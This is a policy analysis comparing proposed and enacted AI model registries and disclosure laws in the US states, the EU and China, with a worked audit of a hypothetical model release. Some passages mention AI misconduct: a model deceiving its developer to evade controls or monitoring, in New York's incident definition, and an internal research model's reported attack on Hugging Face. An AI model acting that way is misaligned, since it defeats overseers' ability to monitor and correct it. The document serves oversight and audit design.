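McKernon and colleagues use measures of size to decide which models enter the registry. Capability would be the ideal criterion, but they considered tests of it too unreliable. A model enters if its training took at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens, or if it has at least 10^12 active parameters. The threshold for operations drops to 10^23 for models that developers trained mainly on data from a dangerous field, such as biology or cyberattacks, or that have demonstrably made work in such a field easier for newcomers. These thresholds exclude every model released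 before 2024.

Tern has 400 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 35 trillion tokens, both well below the limits. Unless its skill at cyberattacks also qualifies it, it qualifies only because of its computation, 1.04 × 10^26 operations. But the design allows a reported figure to differ from an independent assessment by up to 10%. If that tolerance also applied at the threshold, Alder could report 9.5 × 10^25 operations and keep Tern out of the registry.

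The threshold also becomes outdated. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using between a sixth and an eighth of the computation. McKernon and colleagues would therefore keep adjusting the threshold.

One model can have dozens of versions, and a full filing for each would overwhelm both the developer and the office. GPT-3, for example, began as eight models and grew to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues borrow a solution from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register several strengths of the same medicine together. Alder would register a family of models and give full details only for the most capable version on each measure. A new version would need another full filing if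 it exceeded the previous best by 20% in size, computation, data or a test of a dangerous ability. Otherwise Alder would report only its name. Versions released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family. Any requirement that applies to one member of a family would apply to all, to discourage developers from putting everything into one family.

For Tern, 20% is about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Alder spent on all the later training that turned the base model into a product. Alder could therefore repeat all of that later training and report only a new name, unless a capability test detected the difference. If each version becomes the baseline for the next, three increases of 15% also make a model 52% larger without a full filing, so the office should measure increases from the last full filing.

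Developers would also confirm or correct their entries twice a year, because a company can weaken the security around an old model or open it to new users. The US Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports in September 2024. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reporting would put constant pressure on developers, while yearly updates would leave entries out of date.

### What developers file, and who makes them

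An entry in the 2024 design begins with a legally responsible company and an emergency contact. Each version has a unique name, a release date and a status, such as "recalled". The developer reports total and active parameters, training computation including fine-tuning, and the amount and types of data. The developer also describes the architecture in outline, the security measures, the model's purpose, which parts of the model are public and how the company monitors it after release. The developer shares the results of any evaluations it ran but does not have to run any particular test.

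McKernon and colleagues leave out the sources of the training data because developers guard them and would resist disclosing them. They also leave out most hardware details, asking mainly for the total capacity of the clusters and the name of any cloud provider. The fields omit a hash of the weights, the parent model and the person who approved the release. An investigator could connect the entry to Alder's audit trail only by the version's name, which works as long as Alder names its versions consistently.

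McKernon and colleagues want a national government to run the registry, since a city would struggle to enforce it and an international body would take longer to agree on one. Countries could later recognise each other's entries. Government staff would do most of the work and build expertise. They warn against outsourcing, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft.

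A developer that fails to register would pay a percentage of its annual turnover or a daily fine. A percentage suits this industry better than a fixed fine because an amount that would ruin a university team would hardly affect a large company. The main pressure to register, however, would come from business customers, who would have to check that the models they use are registered, much as banks have to verify their customers' identities, and would be fined if they didn't. The office would maintain a public search page for these checks and issue certificates to developers.

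This duty could affect a foreign developer that the office can't fine, because the developer's customers would leave. But only models above the thresholds need an entry, so a bank that can't find a model on the search page can't tell whether the model is illegal or just below the thresholds. The bank would have to rely on a guarantee from the developer. McKernon and colleagues expect such guarantees to become part of business contracts, and they see little point in prosecuting individual users.

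Hadfield and colleagues expected a registry to separate scrupulous developers from those who deserve police attention. It would do this only if the police found unregistered models some other way, such as through chip records or a whistleblower. A criminal group or a company that never sells its model has no customers who might ask whether the model is registered, so the registry would provide the least information about some of the developers that governments worry about most.

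### Choosing what to register

Both proposals register models. A government could also register companies, training runs, deployments or clusters of chips, and each choice leaves different gaps.

| Unit | What an entry reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who is responsible, and whom to inspect | How many models the company has and how they differ |
| Training run | Work in progress, including models the company never releases | How anyone uses the result; merges and other changes made without training |
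| Model | Size, abilities and versions | Internal models, if the duty begins at release; changes to prompts and filters |
| Deployment | Who uses which version, with which tools | How the developer trained the model; copies not in use |
| Chip cluster | Who has the means for a large run | What the chips are computing, and for which customer |

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) builds its plan around developers. It covers a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework also uses company size. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. These tests spare small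 companies the paperwork, but they also exclude a small company that cheaply fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, even if it removes the safeguards.

### One model, three companies

Most of the models people use have passed through more than one company, and The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a real case. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made a model called Kimi, and the American company Anysphere built its coding model Composer 2 on a version of it. Suppose that a Canadian insurer now lets its programmers use Composer 2 on the software that pays out claims. Three entries would be needed to connect the companies (the details are invented):

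| Company | Contents of the entry | Link to the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi version with hash 71be, training computation, test results | None |
| Anysphere | Composer 2 with hash d402, computation added, its own test results | Parent hash 71be and Moonshot's entry number |
| Insurer | Use of Composer 2 on claims software since 4 May, tools allowed, approver | Hash d402 and Anysphere's entry number |

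If Composer 2 keeps writing the same security flaw into the claims software, an investigator can follow the links back and test whether Kimi writes it too. If it does, she can search for every other entry with 71be as its parent and warn the companies behind those models.

The 2024 design would not produce this chain. The insurer would check for a registration but file nothing. Anysphere would have to register Composer 2 if the total computation used to train it reached the threshold, but Moonshot may have done most of that computation, and Anysphere might not know the total. Composer 2's entry would have no field for the parent model. If Moonshot had an entry, it might be in a Chinese registry whose numbering the American office doesn't recognise. If Moonshot refused to register in the United States, a strict ban on using unregistered models might stop Anysphere from building on Kimi, unless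 the law let Anysphere file on Moonshot's behalf.

The Trump administration has considered a narrower rule, three people told Reuters in the same article. American companies that use Chinese models, as Airbnb does in its customer service agent, would have to say so on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The rule would record which models companies use but not which models those were built from, so a company that bought Composer 2 could honestly leave out Kimi if its supplier had never mentioned it.

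### Before training or before release

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model just before public release. By then a company has its test results and knows how much computation the fine-tuning took. It also avoids having to register the many experimental models it abandons. They concede that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of it during testing. Their comparisons with other industries also support an earlier date. American companies register a new drug before clinical trials and a pesticide before they manufacture it.

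A duty to register that begins at release never applies to a model a company keeps for internal use. Under the 2024 design, OpenAI would not have had to register the internal research model behind the attack on Hugging Face. ARI's plan would include such models because it treats internal use as deployment and covers a developer from the start of a sufficiently large run. Registration before training would also let inspectors compare declared runs with chip and power readings during training.

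A filing before training can only describe a plan. When Alder began pretraining Tern on 2 March, it could truthfully say that the run would stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The model crossed that threshold in later training, so the law would have to count planned fine-tuning or require a filing when the running total gets close to the threshold.

A registry could also split the filing in two. Alder would send a short notice before training, identifying the cluster and the planned amount of computation, and a full entry before its staff first used the model for real work. At release, Alder would only have to update the entry. The notice would take little effort, but the office would learn of Alder's plans months before the public did.

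### When registration becomes licensing

McKernon and colleagues distinguish their registry from licensing. They define licensing as a system that determines who may engage in an activity, takes effect before a product reaches the market, and includes a way to remove products that fail its requirements. They thought AI safety standards were too immature in 2024 for governments to enforce through licensing.

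The registry applies before release, since a developer can't legally offer a qualifying model to the public without an entry. Whether it also determines who may release a model depends on the registrar's power to refuse or cancel entries. If the office has to accept every complete form, it can't exclude a developer who files honestly. But if an official may reject a developer's description of its security as inadequate, the official is setting a security standard that the developer must meet before selling the model.

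The 2023 proposal makes cancellation the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive filings. Suppose Alder misstates the amount of Tern's training data by 7%, when the 2024 design allows 5%. A fine would hurt only Alder, but cancelling Tern's entry would force its 5,000 business customers to stop using it. The threat of cancellation would also give the office great influence over Alder in any other dispute. To keep registration separate from licensing, a law would have to require the office to accept complete forms by a deadline, reserve cancellation for serious fraud, and let the developer go to court before its customers have to switch.

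Developers may also doubt that a registry's requirements would stay light. McKernon and colleagues deny that a registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, mandatory off-switches and government audits among the rules it could later support. Hadfield and colleagues also call registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for it.

Governments can block models without a registry. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. This news agency report is stronger evidence than the newsletter essay that made a similar claim about Fable.

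Newer bills give the government this power explicitly and attach conditions to it. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would limit the government more. Baker Botts reports that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With a separate procedure like this, a registrar would not need the power to cancel entries for safety reasons. However, Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high bar for intervention, and a policy expert quoted in The Straits Times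 considered its draft reasonable but weaker than the Frontier Act.

### Disclosure without a model registry

Other recent proposals would make companies disclose more without creating a confidential registry of models. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a House bill that would require developers to publish summaries of their training data sources and details of the computation before commercial release. The bill covers data sources, which McKernon and colleagues left out, but exempts fully open-source models, which they wanted to track closely because nobody can withdraw them after release.

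Congress was also considering narrower measures. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a June bill on reporting the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. In September, Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reported on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to The Straits Times.

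O'Reilly, one of the three people behind the 2023 proposal, has since explored using existing filings. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, should specify which AI risks and incidents companies must include in their public reports, such as major outages and errors that affect many customers. This would need no new database, but it would cover only companies that file such reports, and investors may not care about an unreleased model until something goes wrong.

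ARI adapts the SEC's system of quarterly and urgent reports to cover the use of AI to build new AI models. Every quarter, a developer would confidentially report how much of its computing power went to autonomous AI work in each of four areas of research and development, and what share of the results a person had examined. It would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI argues that automated research could advance faster than regulators update their safety standards, and that the evidence is hidden in internal deployments. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on an ARI framework of this kind in late October, when a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's dealings with developers.

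Agents running on Tern might use 12% of Alder's research computing power in spring and 35% by August. Alder would have to report that increase if the regulator's rules counted it as material, but Tern's entry under the 2024 design would not show it.

An auditor can check computing power more easily than a company's guess at how many researchers its agents replace, and ARI would accept that guess only as a supplement. But computing power could mislead, because an agent that tests thousands of settings uses a lot of it for routine work, while one that thinks of a better training method may use almost none. The share of results that people examine is easy to inflate, since a tired engineer can click through hundreds of them in an afternoon. ARI would therefore also ask whether supervisors have enough time and information to verify the work, and whether they can stop a result before other research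 depends on it.

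## What the law requires developers to register, file and keep

By late 2026, three American states, the European Union and China had laws that made AI developers register or file something, but none had set up the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed.

| Law | Who it covers | What they file, and when | What they keep | Who sees it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Unredacted versions of published documents, five years | Office of Emergency Services; public documents for everyone | Up to $1 million per violation |
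| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Company disclosure statement, at least every two years; internal-use summaries every quarter; incidents within 72 hours | As in California | Department of Financial Services; public list of registered companies | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 (in stages, 2027 and 2028) | As in California | Disclosure statement; internal-use summaries every quarter; incidents within 72 hours; yearly outside audit report from 2028 | As in California, plus the audit report while a model is in use and five years more | Emergency management agency and attorney general; redacted audit report for everyone | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
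| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or foreseeing it; signatories of the code also file a risk report at release | Technical documentation, ten years | The Commission's AI Office; customers who build on the model get part | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
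| China, algorithm and generative-AI rules | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment before launch; algorithm details within ten working days after it | Network logs, at least six months | Internet regulator; public lists of services | Up to 100,000 yuan and suspension, unless another law sets the penalty |

### Registering in New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The portal that opened in November belongs to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

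The final text of New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to anyone who has begun training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Tern's pretraining stayed below 10^26 operations, but if Alder already planned the later fine-tuning when pretraining began, the law would cover Alder from that day. The total also includes computing for reinforcement learning, which on the natural reading covers both generating the model's attempts and training on them. That reading puts Tern at 1.04 × 10^26 operations rather than 9.1 × 10^25.

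The same wording seems to leave out the bank that fine-tunes Tern, because the bank itself uses only a tiny fraction of that computing power. National Law Review is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune or modify models to check carefully whether the law applies to them.

Only "large" frontier developers have to register. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue would not count as large, regardless of which models it trains.

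*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists what the disclosure statement must identify. Alder would give its trading names, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contact people. If it is privately held, it would also list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so if Alder later went public, it might have no owners to list.

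Nothing on this list identifies a model, a training run, a dataset or a cluster of chips. An official reading Alder's statement would learn who owns Alder and whom to call, but not that Tern exists. Alder would have to renew the statement every two years, after a material change, or when it transfers ownership of a frontier model, but the listed contents would still concern only the company. DIGIT publishes the names of the companies that have filed.

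The list may be only a minimum, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and another section of the act lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements. DIGIT might be able to ask for the names and hashes of models without a new law, though a developer might argue in court that the legislature meant the statement to cover only information about companies.

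A state spokeswoman would not explain how New York will act against companies that fail to register, Infobae reported. Section 1428 allows a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. This comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The section also bars unregistered large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, but the act sets out no procedure for shutting a model down.

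The attorney general can seek much larger penalties under New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), for instance when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. Whether the disclosure statement is such a document is debatable. National Law Review reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

### What New York receives after registration

Every three months, or on another schedule it agrees with DIGIT, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. According to National Law Review, the department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due on 30 April. The developer decides how to make the assessment and what to put in the summary. Alder might therefore report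 only that it had assessed "our most capable internal models" and found the risk acceptable, and DIGIT would have to ask which checkpoints it meant.

Information about individual models appears mainly in the transparency report, which a developer publishes on its website by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this. The report does not have to disclose the amount of computation, the training data, the parent model or who approved the release.

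Developers also have some freedom to decide when a changed model needs a new report, because each large developer's published safety framework explains how it judges whether a modification is substantial. Alder could reasonably decide that the short run to repair Tern's tables was not substantial. The new system prompt and the missing content filter are harder to judge, because the risk may have grown even though the weights stayed the same.

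The 72-hour duty to report incidents covers less than its name suggests. A *critical safety incident* is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from specified kinds of incident;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
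- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

Stealing a copy of Tern's weights would therefore not be a reportable incident under the first heading until somebody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified only under the fourth heading. To decide this, an official would need to know whether the models had deceived OpenAI and what the run was for, which OpenAI's talk left unclear.

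The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. DIGIT would therefore need a reliable record of who at the company knew what, and when. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority such as the police.

### What five-year retention covers

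A company that publishes a document under the RAISE Act may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. This provision doesn't require the company to keep any other records. If Alder publishes its framework in full, it can delete Tern's training logs, checkpoints and approval records at any time without violating the provision.

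An earlier version of the act, described in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, would have required developers to keep documentation about the safety protocol for five years and undergo an outside audit every year. It would also have covered models that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, if the distillation cost at least $5 million. The final text has none of these provisions.

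National Law Review nevertheless advises developers to preserve their evaluations, approvals and evidence for public statements. This is sensible advice, because a large developer can be liable for a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It can also be liable for breaking its own framework, so if Alder's framework promises a tamper-evident audit trail for every release, that promise becomes enforceable. But the act doesn't require Alder to promise this, and the threat of a penalty gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

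### California and Illinois

California's law came before New York's and uses the same thresholds. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four main duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before offering a new model to others, sending risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and reporting critical safety incidents. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel for the risk assessments and incident reports. California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement, so the state has to work out for itself which companies should be filing.

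*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, examines how California could put the law into practice. It describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The study treats several basic choices as undecided, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Three people who wrote or advised on the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, which all have a direct interest in those choices.

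The four duties don't provide the evidence needed for the "verify" half of this approach. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but no logs or audit trails to check them against.

Illinois requires a yearly independent audit under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. In its engrossed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the full report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, so if Alder retired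 Tern in 2031, it would keep the report until 2036. This duty doesn't cover the logs the auditor examined.

In Illinois, the duty to file a disclosure statement starts in January 2027, and the safety framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The penalties match New York's, according to *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. The Illinois law also calls for the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare models and to notice when a developer changes its claims.

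Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and expects them to work as a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The laws largely share definitions but set different deadlines. If Alder discovers a critical safety incident at noon on 1 March, it has until noon on 4 March to tell New York and Illinois, and until 16 March to tell California.

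### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more information about each model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

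Tern would pass 10^25 operations on the seventh day of pretraining. The notice would be due two weeks after Alder learned this from its plans, possibly before the run began. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore call for providers to estimate the total before a large pretraining run starts. Alder may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission publishes a list of models that pose systemic risk.

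The act also requires technical documentation for all general-purpose models except some open-source ones. Annex XI requires developers to document the model's architecture, number of parameters, release date, training methods, main design choices, the type and origin of the data, and the computation and time used in training. For models with systemic risk, they must also describe their evaluations. This documentation would supply much of the information missing from Alder's American filings, but the AI Office has to request it. The annex does not require hashes or a history of checkpoints.

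What a company must keep, and for how long, depends partly on whether it has signed the Code of Practice. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk keep the standard model form and give the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards at release. They also keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessment for at least ten years, which brings the code closer than any of the state laws to requiring an approval record. Signatories must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. They must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

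Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. But Article 54 of the AI Act requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This applies whether or not the developer signed the code, so the Commission could still obtain the documentation of an American company that refused.

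A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is large. The Commission's guidelines set the line at one third of the computation used to train the original, which for Tern is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Another company could repeat all the later training that Alder used to turn its base model into a product, about 2 × 10^25 operations, and remain an ordinary customer. A company that doesn't know how much computation the original took compares its own work with a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The bank's variant falls far below either figure, and so would a fine-tuning run that removed Tern's safeguards, because this takes very little computation.

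The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company for supplying false information as well as for breaking the rules. If Alder earned $2 billion a year, a 3% fine would be $60 million, or 60 times New York's maximum for a first violation. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

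The EU rules apply mainly to models on the European market. According to a recital, the duties should not apply to a company's own model that it uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI might have argued that this exception covered its internal research model, but an official could reply that a model able to attack outside companies does affect people's rights.

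### China's filings

China has the most developed filing system, but officials designed it to supervise what online services show the public. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022 apply to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". A company must file its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching such a service. Rules of August 2023 added a security assessment for generative AI services that meet the same description. Neither duty depends on the amount of computation used, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

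The purpose is clearest in the technical requirements for the assessment, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A company must inspect at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The list of risks it must test for begins with political ones, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. A regulator with this file would know a lot about what a chatbot refuses to discuss, but little about how much computation was used to train the model or which checkpoint it came from.

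The Chinese system does better than the American and European ones at telling users which model a service is built on. A company that builds a service on another company's filed model registers with the local office of the regulator and displays the model's name and filing number to users. A Chinese insurer's customers could therefore find out whose model the insurer was using, which is the link that was missing between Composer 2 and Kimi in the American example. The filing number doesn't identify an exact set of weights, so it would not show which update was running on a particular day.

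### The American federal duty, and what may replace it

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement that covered training itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report planned and current training, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of adversarial tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

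In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make this reporting quarterly and have it cover activities planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. No state has replaced the reports on computing clusters, which an inspector could have compared with the training runs that developers declared.

Congress had not replaced them either, and the Frontier Act was still a bill in mid-October. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend development, but that power would be hard to use well without knowing which runs are under way.

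A federal law could also preempt these state laws, since valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order aiming to override state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state statute on its own, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York opened its portal eleven months after the order.

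All three state laws allow federal rules to replace some of their own requirements. The offices in California and New York may let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's, if it is at least as strict, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of more of its act's requirements, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. These provisions would not protect the state filings if Congress decided to abolish them.

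### Which questions the filings can answer

Suppose Tern is on sale in all these places and an investigator wants to know who trained it. She can confirm from New York's list that Alder is a large frontier developer, and the disclosure statement may show who owns Alder. She would find Tern's release date in Alder's transparency report. She would have to go to the AI Office for the data, computation and training methods, since it can demand the technical documentation. In China's file, she would find the name of the company that provides the public service and the results of the service's content tests.

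She would have much less success with the bank's fine-tuned variant. The bank does not count as a large frontier developer in any of the three states, if the New York wording means what it appears to, and it has not done enough training to count as a provider in the EU. In China it would probably have to file or register if it offered the variant to the public, but not if only its staff used it.

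Deployment records can show who approved a model and who used it. The American filings name contact people at Alder but not the chair who signed Tern's release. An Illinois auditor could see the approval if she needed it to judge compliance. In the EU, a signatory's record of key decisions might include the approval, though the code would let the signatory describe a committee without naming its members. Only the Chinese rules routinely link a public service to the model it runs on, and none of the five regimes requires a central record of the hash of the model running on a given day.

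All five also depend on developers to declare what they have done. If Alder trained a second model for its own staff and told nobody, its New York statement would still be accurate, because the statement did not list any models.

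## How auditors and investigators use the records

Someone must compare a developer's filings with the records behind them to learn whether the filings are true. Auditors do this routinely, starting from a statement the company has made, while investigators start from something that went wrong and work backwards.

### An audit of one release

Suppose an auditor visits Alder in September to examine the release of Tern. She decides to test a claim from Alder's published framework, that every version of Tern passes its tests and receives approval before customers use it. She chooses this claim because "Tern is safe" is too broad to test.

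Next she needs the population, a complete list of the cases the claim covers. Alder offers its list of approvals, but a version that went live without approval wouldn't be on it, so she asks for the logs of the machines that answer customers. She also asks for the scheduler's list of training runs, to see where the weights came from. Since 4 June the machines have loaded two sets of weights, c7d2 and e04f, and 1,200 edits to prompts and filters.

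The auditor checks both sets of weights and draws a random sample of 59 edits. If 5% of all edits lacked approval, a sample of this size would include at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^59). Even if every sampled edit was approved, a few dozen unapproved edits could remain. She also reads some edits that look odd, such as those made in the middle of the night, but leaves them out of the calculation because she did not pick them at random.

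The auditor then chooses a machine and watches an engineer hash the weights on it. The hash is c7d2, which matches the evaluation record and the approval. If Alder had converted the weights to a smaller number format before release, the auditor would ask for the conversion record and tests of the converted copy.

An auditor finds the log entry "evaluation completed", which passes every hash check. To find out whether it is true, she asks for the test plan and the raw results. The plan lists 300 cyberattack tasks, but the results cover only 200. She can tell the entry is false only because the team kept its raw results and wrote down the number of tests it planned before running them.

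The dates for e04f also conflict. It began answering customers at 09:20 on 12 June, and its approval is dated 11 June. But the approval is entry 31 in the log, and the accounting firm that acts as a witness recorded only 19 entries at noon on 12 June, so somebody wrote the approval after the launch. There may be an honest explanation, such as the committee agreeing by telephone and an assistant typing up the decision later.

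The auditor interviews the chair, the committee members and the engineer separately, and asks for their accounts before showing them the log. The chair remembers a telephone call, but two members do not. She also asks how the committee answered the member who wanted two more weeks of tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers such conversations the main thing an auditor needs. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

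Her report lists the exceptions, the cases in which the claim turned out to be false or she found no evidence for it:

| Exception | Evidence | Rating | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 300 cyberattack tests never ran | Test plan, raw results | High | Run them now, and count the results before anyone signs "completed" |
| e04f reached customers before its written approval | Machine logs, witness's count | High | Prevent manual launches, and record when a decision was made as well as when someone wrote it down |
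| No outside test of the filter, although the waiver ended on 1 July | Waiver, no test report | Medium | Test the filter or withdraw Tern until somebody has |

Alder's managers respond to each exception and name a person to fix it by a set date. Gomez and colleagues use this format for a sample finding about record-keeping. In their hypothetical case, a company's routine deletion removed the conversations around an incident before investigators could read them, and the auditor recommends keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days.

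### How sure an auditor can be

Auditors distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor needs enough evidence to state positively that a control works, while limited assurance typically means that she found no sign that it doesn't. Which of the two she can offer depends on what the company lets her see. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four types:

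| Type | Examples | A test it makes possible | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety framework, board minutes | Did any release go ahead despite unresolved objections? | Low |
| Procedural | Written procedures, data-filtering records | Would the control work if staff followed it? | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, incident reports, full reports of simulated attacks | Do staff follow it, and do their fixes reach the root cause? | Medium to high |
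| Technical | Weights, system logs, evaluation results, code changes | Are the tested and deployed weights the same? | Highest |

If Alder had shown the auditor only its framework and procedures, she would have found a sensible approval process and missed the first two exceptions. Gomez and colleagues recommend that an auditor without technical access offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects her conclusions.

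A technical evaluator would instead have given Tern cyberattack tasks and counted how many it solved, without asking who approved the release. An internal auditor examines the company's controls and reports to its board. An external auditor may run the same checks, but she comes from another organisation and her conclusions can serve a regulator or the public. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found that outside scrutiny of frontier developers consisted mostly of technical evaluations and security certificates. They saw little evidence that it covered governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

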